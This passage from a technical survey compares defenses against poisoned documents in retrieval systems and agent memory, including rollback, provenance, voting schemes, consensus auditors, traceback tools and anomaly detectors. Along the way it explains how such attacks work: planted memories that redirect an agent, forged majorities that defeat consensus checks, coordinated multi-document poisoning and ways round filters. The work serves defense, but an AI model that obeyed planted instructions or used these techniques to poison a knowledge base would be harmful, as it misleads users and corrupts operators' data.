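Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, compared this kind of rollback with other methods in a small simulation of eight tasks. In one, an agent reads a malicious travel document and stores two notes. The first tells it to consult a restricted file about reimbursements, and the second correctly records a contractor's meal allowance of $45 a day. The challenge is to remove the first note without losing the second. The results for a memory that stores separate entries were:

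| Method | Attack still works | Later harmless questions answered correctly | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleanup | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Erase all memory | No | 0% | 8 |
| Delete all derived copies without rebuilding any | No | 0% | 8 |
| Roll back and rerun everything since | No | 75% | 17 |
| Delete derived copies and rerun only the affected writing steps | No | 75% | 9 |

Deleting the derived copies also deleted the meal allowance, because the agent had stored it in the same session as the poison. Rerunning the writing step with clean inputs restored it. The system without cleanup used eight calls, so selective repair apparently added only one call, while the rollback added nine. Selective repair lost this advantage when memory was a single running summary, because the system could not separate the poisoned part from the rest and had to do a full rollback.

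The simulation used fixed rules instead of a language model. Uyar then repeated two of the tasks three times each with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B. The attack continued in all six runs without cleanup and stopped in all six with selective repair. In every test, the operator already knew which document was malicious.

Rollback can also cause new harm outside the system. In the supplier example, restoring the agent's memory to the day before the invoice would also erase its record of the payment. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restored this way may send the same payment again. The rollback therefore has to leave the log of outside actions intact.

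### Purging by source and human review

An operator who does not know which document was malicious can delete every memory from sources that the company does not trust. Munirathinam tested this with PurgeBench, a benchmark that adds 30 poisoned entries of five types to an agent's memory and scores the cleanup:

score = harmonic mean of (share of poison removed, share of useful memories kept) × resistance to the poison's return

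The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab / (a + b), which is zero if either number is zero. A perfect cleanup scores 1, while doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison, and erasing everything scores zero because it keeps no useful memories.

Purging by untrusted source scored 0.64, the highest of the seven methods. It removed four of the five types of poison, including dormant entries and poisoned procedures. If the types were equally common, it removed 80% of the poison and would have scored 0.89 if no useful memories had been lost and no poison had returned. On that assumption, the purge must have destroyed some useful memories, let some poison return, or both.

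Detectors that examine an entry's content scored only 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. Those tested look for the typical wording of injected commands and for leaked secrets, but the poison consisted of plausible false statements.

The only automatic methods that removed the fifth type also destroyed legitimate memories. Entries of this type contain an instruction within an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. Purging by source doesn't remove them, and deleting them would also delete the genuine facts. Munirathinam's recovery tool instead quarantines suspicious entries from trusted sources so that a person can decide what to do with them.

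The three approaches destroy different things:

| Approach | What it destroys | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Everything learned since the backup, except what the system can rebuild | Poison older than the backup, and copies in other stores |
| Purge by source | Useful memories from the untrusted source | Poison inside memories from trusted sources |
| Human review | Little, apart from the reviewer's time and entries rejected by mistake | Poison that nothing flagged or that the reviewer accepts |

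Rollback makes most sense when the operator finds the poison quickly, because little useful memory has built up since. Purging by source suits an agent that learns mostly from its own users and rarely needs to remember what it read elsewhere. The same purge could remove most of what an agent knows if its job is to read outside email. Munirathinam's tool reduces this risk by previewing each deletion and keeping purged entries restorable by default. An application that ignores the deletion mark would then have the problem Shen and colleagues found.

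The evidence for human review is the weakest. Munirathinam planned a study with outside reviewers but had not run it, so nobody knows how often reviewers would spot an instruction hidden in a genuine memory. The scores for the automatic methods also need confirmation, because the same person built the benchmark and the recovery tool, and 30 entries is a small sample.

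## Provenance as a defense

Purging by source scored highest in PurgeBench, but an operator can do it only if each memory has a record of where it came from, known as its provenance. Provenance can also help before any harm occurs, by keeping a planted document out or limiting what it can influence.

### What a provenance record must hold

Take the wiki page from the last section, which gives the wrong bank account for a supplier. A useful record has five fields:

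| Field | In the example | What it lets the operator do |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The account that saved the page | Find everything else this account wrote |
| Channel | The company wiki | Apply stricter rules to some sources than to others |
| Time | When the account saved the page and when the system indexed it | List the answers that could have used it |
| Version | A revision number and a fingerprint of the exact text | See what the model read, even if somebody has since edited the page |
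| Parent record | For the agent's payment note, the page and session it came from | Find derived copies |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), recommends two such measures for retrieval systems. One is an allowlist, which admits documents only from approved sources, and the other is a provenance label that stays with the text. A payment assistant with an allowlist might accept bank details only from the finance department's database, so the wiki page would never enter its index. With labels, the assistant could index the page but ignore it for questions about payments. After an incident, the labels also show which other documents came from the same account.

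### Proof of origin and proof of truth

A digital signature can prove that the holder of a certain key approved a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. The attacker in *ConfusedPilot* was an employee who was allowed to save files, so a provenance record for the false sales report would have been accurate in every field. The same is true of a document that an attacker saves from a colleague's stolen account, unless something about the login looks wrong.

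Proof of origin helps against impersonation. Several attacks described earlier use a fake endorsement from an institution or imitate a research paper. A system that checks who published a page can ignore the authority the page claims, whereas a model that sees only the text has to judge that claim by the text's style.

### Weighting sources: ReliabilityRAG

A system can give sources more or less weight instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) use a page's rank in web search results as a sign of its reliability. They argue that an attacker can reach a low position more easily than the top one because search engines have fought manipulation for two decades. The method also accepts explicit scores, such as citation counts.

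With ten retrieved documents, it works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops documents that do not help to answer it.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.
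4. The model writes the final answer from that set.

In an example with five documents, two of them planted, documents 1, 2 and 3 form one set of agreeing documents, and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another. The system picks the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5. The number of agreeing documents matters more than rank, which only breaks ties.

Rank matters more when there are 50 documents. The system then draws 20 random samples of two documents each, generates an answer from each, and runs the contradiction check on the 20 answers. The chance of drawing a document falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. If the system has dropped no documents beforehand, the top-ranked document has about a 10% chance in each draw and the fiftieth about 0.06%.

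The table shows the share of correct answers on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a benchmark of news questions, with GPT-4o-mini and one false passage among 50 documents:

| System | No attack | False passage ranked 1st | Ranked 25th | Ranked 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 71% | 45% | 61% | 61% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 77% | 64% | 75% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG gives the most weight to the document ranked first. In a test with planted commands and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, attacks against it succeeded about 22% of the time when the planted document ranked first and 1% of the time when it ranked last. Because of this weighting, two rival defenses that ignore rank did better when the planted document ranked first.

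#### The guarantee

Shen and colleagues prove that the ten-document version will probably exclude every planted document if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the contradiction checker is accurate enough. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. If the checker makes no mistakes, the method works whenever fewer than half are planted.

The formulas set strict limits on the checker's errors. With 20 documents, four of them planted, the checker can report a false contradiction for at most about 3% of genuine pairs and miss at most about 16% of the contradictions between genuine and planted documents. Even in simulations with higher error rates, planted documents almost never survived unless they made up at least about 3 of 10 documents or 7 of 20.

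Both the proof and the simulations assume that the checker's errors are independent. A carefully worded passage could break this assumption by misleading the checker in the same way against every genuine document. The researchers tried one such wording, which made the model give both the correct and the false answer. When the planted document ranked first among 50, it stayed in the final set for 72% of questions instead of 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often chose the correct answer of the two.

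The one-fifth limit is also a share of the relevant documents, not of everything retrieved. In the study's question-answering datasets, only 19 to 31% of the search results, or about two or three in ten, contained the correct answer word for word. A single planted document would then make up at least a quarter of the relevant ones, so the guarantee would often not cover it.

#### Rank as a measure of trust

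Rank in a company's own index is much weaker evidence of reliability than rank in a web search engine, because the index ranks chunks by similarity to the question, which attackers optimize. Even the experiments in *ReliabilityRAG* do not quite test a search engine's ranking, because the paper reordered Google's results with a relevance model and then placed the planted document at a chosen position.

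For company files, Shen and colleagues suggest using the author's seniority, how often people open the file, or the date of its last update. The date could backfire, since a newly planted document is often the most recent one on its subject. Seniority fails if the attacker takes over a manager's account.

The extra checks took little time. With Mistral 7B, the median response time rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten documents and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50.

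### Limiting what untrusted text can influence: Cordon-MAS

A model can recognize a suspicious passage and still repeat its claim, as the deep-research agents did in the tests described earlier. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in ordinary RAG. Telling the model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text lowered the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%.

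Their alternative is information-flow control, which restricts the data that each part of a system may receive. In Cordon-MAS, the component that writes the answer never reads the retrieved documents. Four components share the work:

- The extractor reads the documents and turns them into short claims, each with its source. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes "Coltsfoot, supports, sleep".
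- The auditor compares the claims and rejects risky ones.
- The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
- The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims.

The auditor scores each claim as

risk = influence × (1 − support)

where influence measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and support is the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. A planted claim that would change the answer completely and has no support scores 1. If influence cannot exceed 1, any claim with at least 35% support passes, however much it changes the answer.

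#### Attack success and usefulness

Across five benchmarks with about 50 questions each, an attack modeled on Confundo, which planted one document per question, succeeded 2.1% of the time against Cordon-MAS and 27.5% of the time against an undefended system. On SciFact, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time in the main test but 26.5% in a separate sample of 100 questions, so the 2.1% average may be too optimistic.

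The system also declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack. Approximate results per 100 such questions were:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53 | 47 | 0 |
| Cordon-MAS | 49 | 11 | 40 |

Cordon-MAS gave almost as many correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade for a medical assistant whose users can look elsewhere, but a customer-service chat that declines two questions in five may be of little use. The system answered only 40% of questions on HotpotQA, because the extractor reads each document separately and cannot connect facts across them. The auditor also treats a true claim as risky if it appears in only one document. The extra steps more than double the response time and nearly triple the cost.

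#### Why the audit matters more than the separation

Yu and colleagues also removed components one at a time. The average ASR rose from 6% with the full system to 29% without the gate and 41% without the auditor. The last figure is higher than the 27.5% for an undefended system in the main test, though the two tests may not be fully comparable, since the full system also did worse in this one. Still, the result suggests that keeping raw text away from the synthesizer gives little protection by itself. The separation removes commands and persuasive wording, but a false statement survives as a short claim unless the auditor rejects it.

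The auditor relies on agreement between documents, so planted documents that support one another can defeat it. Such groups got past the auditor in 70% of cases and through the whole system in 63%. Five CorruptRAG documents per question succeeded on 26% of SciFact questions, even after the researchers added a check against the model's parametric knowledge. None succeeded on Natural Questions.

The researchers conclude that the auditor needs evidence from outside the retrieved text, such as provenance. Even a record of each chunk's parent document would help against a single poisoned document. If a system treats each chunk as a separate source, two chunks of one planted page can count as independent support for each other. The parent record lets the auditor see that both came from the same page.

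### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a planted document gets past these defenses, an operator can still look for it by working backward from a wrong answer. The group that designed CorruptRAG has built two systems for this, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. Both require the question, the wrong answer and access to the knowledge base, but not the parameters of the retriever or the language model.

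*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which retrieves the top five texts for the question and asks a language model whether each one pushes toward the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It removes the texts that do and searches again until it has found five texts that the model classifies as harmless. Repeating the search matters because removing one planted text can move another into the top five.

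In tests with three attacks on three benchmarks, RAGForensics wrongly flagged 0.4 to 2.7% of genuine texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. At the highest false-positive rate, with about five genuine texts examined per report, it would wrongly flag roughly one text for every seven reports.

In these tests, the attacker planted at least five texts per question. If the attacker planted only one and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of flagged texts would be genuine at the highest false-positive rate, compared with about 3% with five. An operator looking for a single poisoned document therefore has more reason to read the flagged texts before deleting them.

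#### RAGOrigin

RAGForensics fails when the attacker wants the system to refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that the commands in texts written for this attack also mislead the model that judges the texts. Their system, RAGOrigin, instead calculates a score for each text.

It first ranks the knowledge base by similarity to the question and tests the texts in groups of five, starting from the top. It stops once half of the groups tested no longer produce the wrong answer. Each text in these groups then gets the average of three standardized scores:

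- how similar its embedding is to the question's
- how well a language model can predict the question from the text
- how likely the text makes the model to give the reported wrong answer

A clustering program splits the texts into two groups by score and flags the higher-scoring group. On Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question, the two systems compared as follows:

| Attack | RAGForensics: genuine texts flagged | RAGForensics: planted texts missed | RAGOrigin: genuine texts flagged | RAGOrigin: planted texts missed |
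|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks that promote a false answer | 4–5% | 0–1% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Four attacks that force a refusal | 0–2% | 61–80% | 0–1% | 0% |

Across five benchmarks, deleting the texts that RAGOrigin flagged lowered the attack success rate to 1% or less. When the texts that RAGForensics flagged were deleted instead, the refusal attacks still succeeded 55 to 97% of the time. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight GPUs. The nine attacks in its main test did not include CorruptRAG.

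Because RAGOrigin always splits the texts into two groups, it will flag some texts even if none were planted. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from its parametric knowledge. This check identified 97% of errors that occurred without an attack. It would miss an error caused by an outdated page that nobody planted, and either system might flag that page as poisoned. The page may need correcting anyway, but the flag is not evidence of an attack.

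#### The need for a report

Neither system starts until somebody reports a wrong answer, and a persuasive document gives users little reason to do so. In the hypothetical company from the first section, the poisoned document caused 10 wrong answers a day. If one in 50 people who receive a wrong answer reports it, the first report will arrive after five days on average, by which time about 50 people will have been misled.

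Attackers can also send reports. They could get genuine documents flagged and deleted by reporting a correct answer as wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the results before any documents are deleted.

#### Needle-in-RAG and the need for logs

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the knowledge base as it stands after a bad answer is reported. If the attacker has already deleted the poisoned document, as in one of the *ConfusedPilot* tests, neither can find it. RAGCharacter, the system Cui and Liu (2026) present in *Needle-in-RAG*, avoids this problem by logging each question and answer with the document identifiers, the chunk boundaries and the exact text the model received.

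When someone reports a wrong answer, RAGCharacter returns to the log and picks out suspicious phrases. It hides one, gives the model the remaining text and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. If it does, the answer depended on that phrase. In tests with two benchmarks, five kinds of attack and six models, RAGCharacter had the best overall balance between finding the responsible phrase and not flagging too much of the surrounding text.

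This precision is useful when an attacker has added a sentence to a genuine page, because the operator can remove only that sentence.

The method works better against a single planted document than against several passages that together support the wrong answer, because hiding one of several may leave the answer unchanged. A company must also keep its logs for as long as the harm might go unnoticed. If it keeps them for only 30 days, it cannot use them to trace a memory that an agent wrote six weeks earlier. Keeping logs longer increases the privacy risk, since they contain employees' questions and extracts from confidential files.

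### Where the trail breaks

#### Copied text

If a colleague copies the false account number from the wiki into a new report, the report's record will correctly name a trusted author and today's date, but it will have no parent record unless the software tracks copying. Purging everything by the wiki page's author would miss the report. An auditor like the one in Cordon-MAS might also count the two documents as independent evidence for the account number. Comparing texts can reveal a copied paragraph but is much less useful for a single retyped number.

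#### Summaries

A signature covers the exact text of a document, so it no longer matches once the system splits or summarizes that document. The system therefore has to check the signature when the document arrives and then attach its own provenance record to every piece. Summarizing often loses that record (see the previous section). Cordon-MAS partly avoids this by storing a source with each claim, but a short claim can omit an important condition. In the supplier example from *MemSecBench*, the agent stored payment details without their expiry date.

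#### Memories that mix sources

If a memory combines an employee's instructions with text from a web page, its label can follow the most trusted source or the least trusted one. The first choice lets a planted claim gain the employee's authority. The second is safer, but the untrusted label spreads quickly. If 5% of an agent's sessions include untrusted text and each summary combines 20 sessions, about 64% of the summaries will contain some, and a rule that blocks untrusted memories would block most of what the agent has stored. Storing each fact separately with its own sources avoids some of this, but it requires a larger memory and more records to maintain.

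The agent's own actions can also give a false claim a trustworthy source. If the agent pays the wrong account and then saves the account number again from the receipt, the new memory's provenance record accurately names the bank as its source. To trace the new memory back to the planted page, the operator needs a log that links the receipt to the payment and the payment to the memory that prompted it.

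## Agreement among documents as a defense

A false document can have an accurate provenance record, so another defense is to compare a document's claim with those in other documents. If one of k retrieved documents is poisoned, the others should outweigh it. ReliabilityRAG and Cordon-MAS both rely partly on this idea, which goes back to RobustRAG. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents that system, which is designed for cases where most retrieved passages are genuine.

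### RobustRAG: separate answers, then a count

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so a planted one can change how it treats the rest. RobustRAG keeps them apart:

1. The system splits the k passages into groups. By default, each passage is its own group.
2. The model answers the question from each group separately, or replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. The system discards the "I don't know" replies.
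3. The system extracts keywords from the remaining answers and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing to its count.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
5. The model answers the question again from those keywords alone, without seeing any passage.

Counting keywords lets the system treat "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" as the same answer. For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. For longer texts, a second version works one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when given each passage, and no passage can add more than 1 to the total.

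Reading each retrieved passage separately removes much of CorruptRAG's advantage. The planted passage claims that other sources are outdated, but the model sees this claim only when reading that passage. The claim therefore cannot discredit the other passages, and the planted passage counts as one vote however persuasive it is.

### A vote among five documents

Suppose a system retrieves five documents, one of them poisoned, and takes a simple vote. The outcome depends on the other four:

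| Retrieved documents | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for the false answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 1 poisoned | 4 | 1 | Correct answer wins |
| 1 correct, 3 irrelevant, 1 poisoned | 1 | 1 | Tie |

In the second case, the irrelevant documents produce no votes, so only one vote counters the poisoned document's. The result could be worse if the model guesses from an irrelevant document instead of abstaining.

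Xiang and colleagues use the same arithmetic to prove that some answers are safe. Let k′ be the number of planted documents. They can push out at most the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the proof counts the votes of the k − k′ that must remain. No attack can change the result if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

The guarantee requires a margin greater than 1, so it holds in the first case, where the margin is 4, but fails in the second, where it is 1. Protection against one poisoned document therefore requires at least two correct documents, and more if any genuine document supports a wrong answer.

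For many questions, fewer than two of the genuine passages retrieved contain the correct answer. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and found that roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the correct answer. The count of relevant passages in the CorruptRAG study also suggests this. If each genuine passage had an independent 30% chance of containing the answer, at least two of the four genuine passages in this example would contain it for only 35% of questions. With ten retrieved passages, nine of them genuine, the figure would be 80%. The real figures are probably lower, because correct passages tend to cluster on well-documented questions.

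RobustRAG's default settings also suit ten passages better than five. The keyword threshold for short answers is the smaller of 3 and 0.2 times the number of answers. With five answers it is 1, so a keyword that appears only in the planted answer survives. The model would then receive both the correct and the false keyword, in alphabetical order and without their counts, even if four answers contained the correct keyword and only one contained the false one. An operator who retrieves five passages would need a higher threshold.

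### What RobustRAG guarantees and what it costs

Xiang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models with ten Google results per question and 100 questions per task. The ranges cover both models and both ways of combining answers:

| Task | Correct without an attack | Guaranteed correct with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
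| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

The guarantee covers any planted text at any rank, even from an attacker who knows exactly how the system works. It is a minimum, and real attacks did less harm than it allows for. Planted commands and PoisonedRAG passages succeeded on at most 15% of the short-answer questions, compared with 37 to 97% without the defense. When half of the ten passages were planted, the guaranteed share fell to zero.

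The guarantee is calculated on a benchmark because it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine. Operators can use it to compare settings before launch, but neither they nor users can use it to confirm that a live answer is safe.

With ten passages, the keyword version calls the model 11 times. Each call handles only one passage, which helped keep response times to between 1.2 and 3.7 times the original across both versions in Xiang and colleagues' tests. Other teams measured larger delays. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that RobustRAG took about six times as long as ordinary RAG, and that Qian's vote was slower still. Part of the difference is probably due to how many calls a system can run in parallel.

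The loss of accuracy on clean data depends on the question. On short answers, Xiang and colleagues found a drop of at most 7 points. Putting three passages in each group eliminated the drop but weakened the guarantee. Wang and colleagues found little change with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but accuracy with Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 53.7% to 45.6% because the model often refused to answer. The largest losses were on HotpotQA, where Quan and colleagues measured drops of 16 to 21 points. A model that reads one document at a time cannot, for example, combine a director's name from one page with a birthplace from another.

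### RAGSentinel: agreement without a vote

RAGSentinel compares documents by their effect on a second, separate model, and so avoids answering the question many times. It works as follows:

1. The second model, an encoder, processes the question alone and then the question with each document. The difference between the two internal states is a vector that represents the document's effect.
2. The system keeps the most responsive dimensions, shortens unusually long vectors and subtracts the average vector, which mostly reflects the shared topic.
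3. It finds the geometric median of the resulting vectors z₁ to z_k.
4. It scores each document by its angle from the median and from its nearest neighbors, and removes those beyond a cutoff.
5. The main model answers once, from at most half of the original documents.

The geometric median is the point x that minimizes

‖x − z₁‖ + … + ‖x − z_k‖

In one dimension this is the ordinary median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3 and the mean is 22, so one extreme value moves the median much less than the mean.

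#### Conditions for its certificate

Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every planted document under three main assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted.
- The genuine documents have similar effects on the encoder.
- Every planted document has an effect clearly different from that of every genuine one.

The last two are much stronger than anything RobustRAG requires. The attacker has some control over the third because they write the planted text. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will stand out this way.

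The second condition is strict. Because step 2 subtracts the average, the vectors add up to zero. With one planted document among ten, the center of the nine genuine vectors is therefore one-ninth as long as the planted vector. The proof also requires this center's length to exceed 1.25 times the largest distance between any two genuine vectors, so no two genuine vectors can be farther apart than about 9% of the planted vector's length. Typical search results, in which some pages answer the question and others are off topic, seem unlikely to meet that condition.

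One of the paper's examples does not meet the conditions of its proof, under which every planted document would have a higher distance score than every genuine one. For a question about retirement accounts, one of two planted documents scored 1.84, while two genuine pages scored 1.92 and 1.95. The filter removed both planted documents, but it also removed those two genuine pages.

#### Results

Quan and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with one PoisonedRAG document among ten. The percentages are averages over the nine combinations:

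| System | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | ASR | Seconds per question, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76% | 50% | 43% | 0.5 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% | 3.2 |
| AstuteRAG | 75% | 69% | 16% | 2.3 |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% | 1.0 |

RAGSentinel had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) but did not answer more questions correctly under attack than the other two defenses. It apparently replaced many of the attacker's answers with other wrong answers or with none. One reason may be that it selects typical documents, which are not always useful. In one example, the question was which network aired a television episode, and RAGSentinel ranked a description of an educational video about teenage love as the most trustworthy document.

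Its protection also weakens well before planted documents become a majority. In a separate test with the same attack, the average ASR rose from 6% with one planted document to 12% with two and 36% with four.

The team also tried three attacks designed to evade the filter. These succeeded on 3 to 11% of questions with Mistral 7B. In each, the attacker wrote 50 ordinary PoisonedRAG texts and chose the one most likely to pass the filter. An attacker who optimized the wording itself might do better. None of the tests included CorruptRAG.

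### AstuteRAG: the model's own knowledge as a witness

When one correct document contradicts one poisoned document, another source could break the tie. AstuteRAG uses the model's parametric knowledge as that source. The model first writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. It then sorts this passage and the retrieved ones, each marked as internal or external, into groups whose members agree, and sets aside irrelevant passages. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable one.

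AstuteRAG can favor retrieved documents over a passage the model writes from memory. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, one model wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi. Four retrieved documents named Jason Lee, and AstuteRAG chose Lee.

The model's own knowledge is a useful extra check when it covers the subject. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right either with retrieval or without it, but not both, on 19.2% of questions. The model's own knowledge was right in 47.4% of these cases and retrieval in the other 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would have been right only about half the time. AstuteRAG chose correctly in about 80%. These conflicts arose from ordinary search results, without an attacker.

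The method helps much less with obscure, private or recent facts. Without retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general trivia benchmark, but only 29.8% on PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects. The model would have no information about a supplier's bank account number. If it correctly declined to write a passage, the vote would still be tied, and if it made one up, the system would have another false claim to resolve.

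The model's memory can support a false answer when a fact has changed. Suppose a company appointed a new chief executive after the model was trained. One retrieved page names the new executive, but a poisoned page and the model's memory both give the old one, so two of the three sources support the false answer. Companies often adopt retrieval to supply private and recent facts, and AstuteRAG offers the least protection for those. TrustRAG also uses parametric knowledge and has the same weakness.

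### A-MemGuard: consensus among memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agent memory. A stored rule such as "always prioritize urgent-looking emails" seems harmless until the agent handles a phishing message. A-MemGuard therefore checks what each memory would lead the agent to do in the current task.

For each retrieved memory, the model writes out how it would reason from that memory to an action. The system reduces this reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, then compares the chains. If one differs too much from the rest, the system drops the memory behind it and saves the faulty chain as a "lesson" in a separate store. Before acting, the agent revises any plan that resembles a stored lesson.

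The abstract reports that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by more than 95%. This matches the retrieval results from a test on an agent for electronic health records, where the AgentPoison attack's success rate at that stage fell from 100% to at most 2%. Its success rate at achieving its final goal fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. On a general question-answering task, attack success in one setup fell only from 48% to 43%.

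The defense worked better when it compared more memories. With Llama on the health records task, the results were:

| Memories compared | Attack achieves its final goal | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 47% |
| 4 | 36% | 64% |
| 6 | 28% | 65% |
| 8 | 4% | 66% |

The percentages suggest that the test had only 47 tasks, so the sharp drop at eight memories needs confirmation. Each extra memory also requires another round of reasoning. The main tests used four memories, and accuracy on harmless tasks ranged from 12 points lower to 14 points higher than with no defense.

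Wei and colleagues assume that most memories are genuine, but an agent also needs several memories that bear on the same decision. If it has only one record of a supplier's account number, as it may, it has nothing to compare that record with. If the supplier really changes banks, the first memory of the new account will be the outlier, and the consensus will still be the old account.

An attacker can also create false agreement. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defense, A-MemGuard stops attacks that insert few entries but fails against FARMA, which adds consistent forgeries to the memory store until they are the majority. A single poisoned document might start a similar process without further action by the attacker, because agents store records of acting on it. A system that ignores where memories came from would count the original entry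 and a later copy as two independent sources.

### When several documents agree on a falsehood

Every defense in this section treats agreement as evidence, which makes sense only if the documents are independent. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) tested an attack that exploits this assumption. Each question had five short planted documents that supported the same false answer in different ways. About 80% of each document was harmless text on the topic, and none mentioned the correct answer. One document might present the false claim as background, while another made it seem plausible.

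They ran the attack in 108 configurations, with two benchmarks, three retrievers, two language models, three values of k and three arrangements of databases. A regression estimated the average effect of each setting on the attack success rate:

| Change | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| Retrieve five documents instead of two | +7.6 points |
| Add a second, clean database | −8.4 points |
| Poison the second database too | +11.0 points |
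| Use graph retrieval instead of keyword search | −6.4 points |

Retrieving more documents had helped voting by bringing in more correct ones, but here it helped the attacker because more of the planted documents reached the model together. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, the same team's earlier study of a more direct attack, found that the number of retrieved documents mattered less and that the effects of a second database were about half as large, although it covered a different set of configurations.

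Individual results varied somewhat from these averages. For example, embedding-based retrieval usually made the system safer, but the advantage was smaller on MS MARCO with five retrieved documents.

The attack is also hard to spot by checking documents one at a time. Pereira and colleagues scored the planted text for visible signs of poisoning, such as direct statements of the false answer, commands and claims of authority. Most of it counted as normal, a far larger share than in the direct attack. They designed the scoring rule themselves, so the result is weak evidence about other detectors.

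They did not test any voting defense, and it is hard to predict how one would perform. The attack works by accumulation, which RobustRAG prevents by showing the model one document at a time. Some of the weaker documents might then produce only "I don't know". But if just two of the five led the model to the false answer, they would outvote a single correct document 2–1. Cordon-MAS, which also looks for support from other documents, usually failed against such groups.

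This attack requires five documents per question, but a single document can also gain extra votes if its chunks are counted separately, if its folder is copied into a second database, or if a colleague's report repeats its claim. Genuine documents can be overcounted in the same way. If ten news sites reprint one agency story, a single reporter, who may be wrong, gets ten votes.

A safer count would give one vote to each independent source. RobustRAG could do this by grouping all chunks from the same page, author or website, although Xiang and colleagues grouped passages only by their position in the results. The system would need a provenance record for each chunk, and an attacker with several accounts could still pose as several sources. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks on agent memory still leave traces in metadata, which defenses miss if they read only the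 content. Agreement among five documents is weaker evidence if new accounts created all of them within the same hour.

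## Detecting anomalous documents

An anomaly detector looks for features that distinguish planted texts from ordinary ones, such as odd wording or an unusually close match with the question. The defenses described earlier instead check where documents came from or compare their claims.

### What detectors measure

Perplexity measures how improbable a text's wording is. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability p, based on the tokens before it. For n tokens,

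perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Strings that a program has optimized token by token tend to have high perplexity. Fluent planted text, like that in *SilentRetrieval*, does not stand out this way. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the perplexities of genuine and planted passages overlapped considerably. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a plain perplexity filter against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The filter missed 41% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 70% of the genuine ones.

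Other detectors use the position of a text's embedding, its overlap with the question, or its effect on the model:

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable wording | Strings optimized token by token | Fluent false statements pass |
| Tight cluster of embeddings | Several similar texts planted for one question | A single document forms no cluster |
| Isolated embedding | A short template unlike ordinary passages | Planted text can resemble an ordinary page |
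| Copied question | Text that repeats the expected question | Text can match the topic without copying |
| Effect on the model's output | Text that changes the answer | A genuine correction also changes the answer |

RAGSentinel and RAGOrigin, described earlier, both use the last signal. Filters that look for injected commands are a separate group. They miss most false statements, as the tests with CorruptRAG and PurgeBench showed.

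### TrustRAG: clusters, then the model's own knowledge

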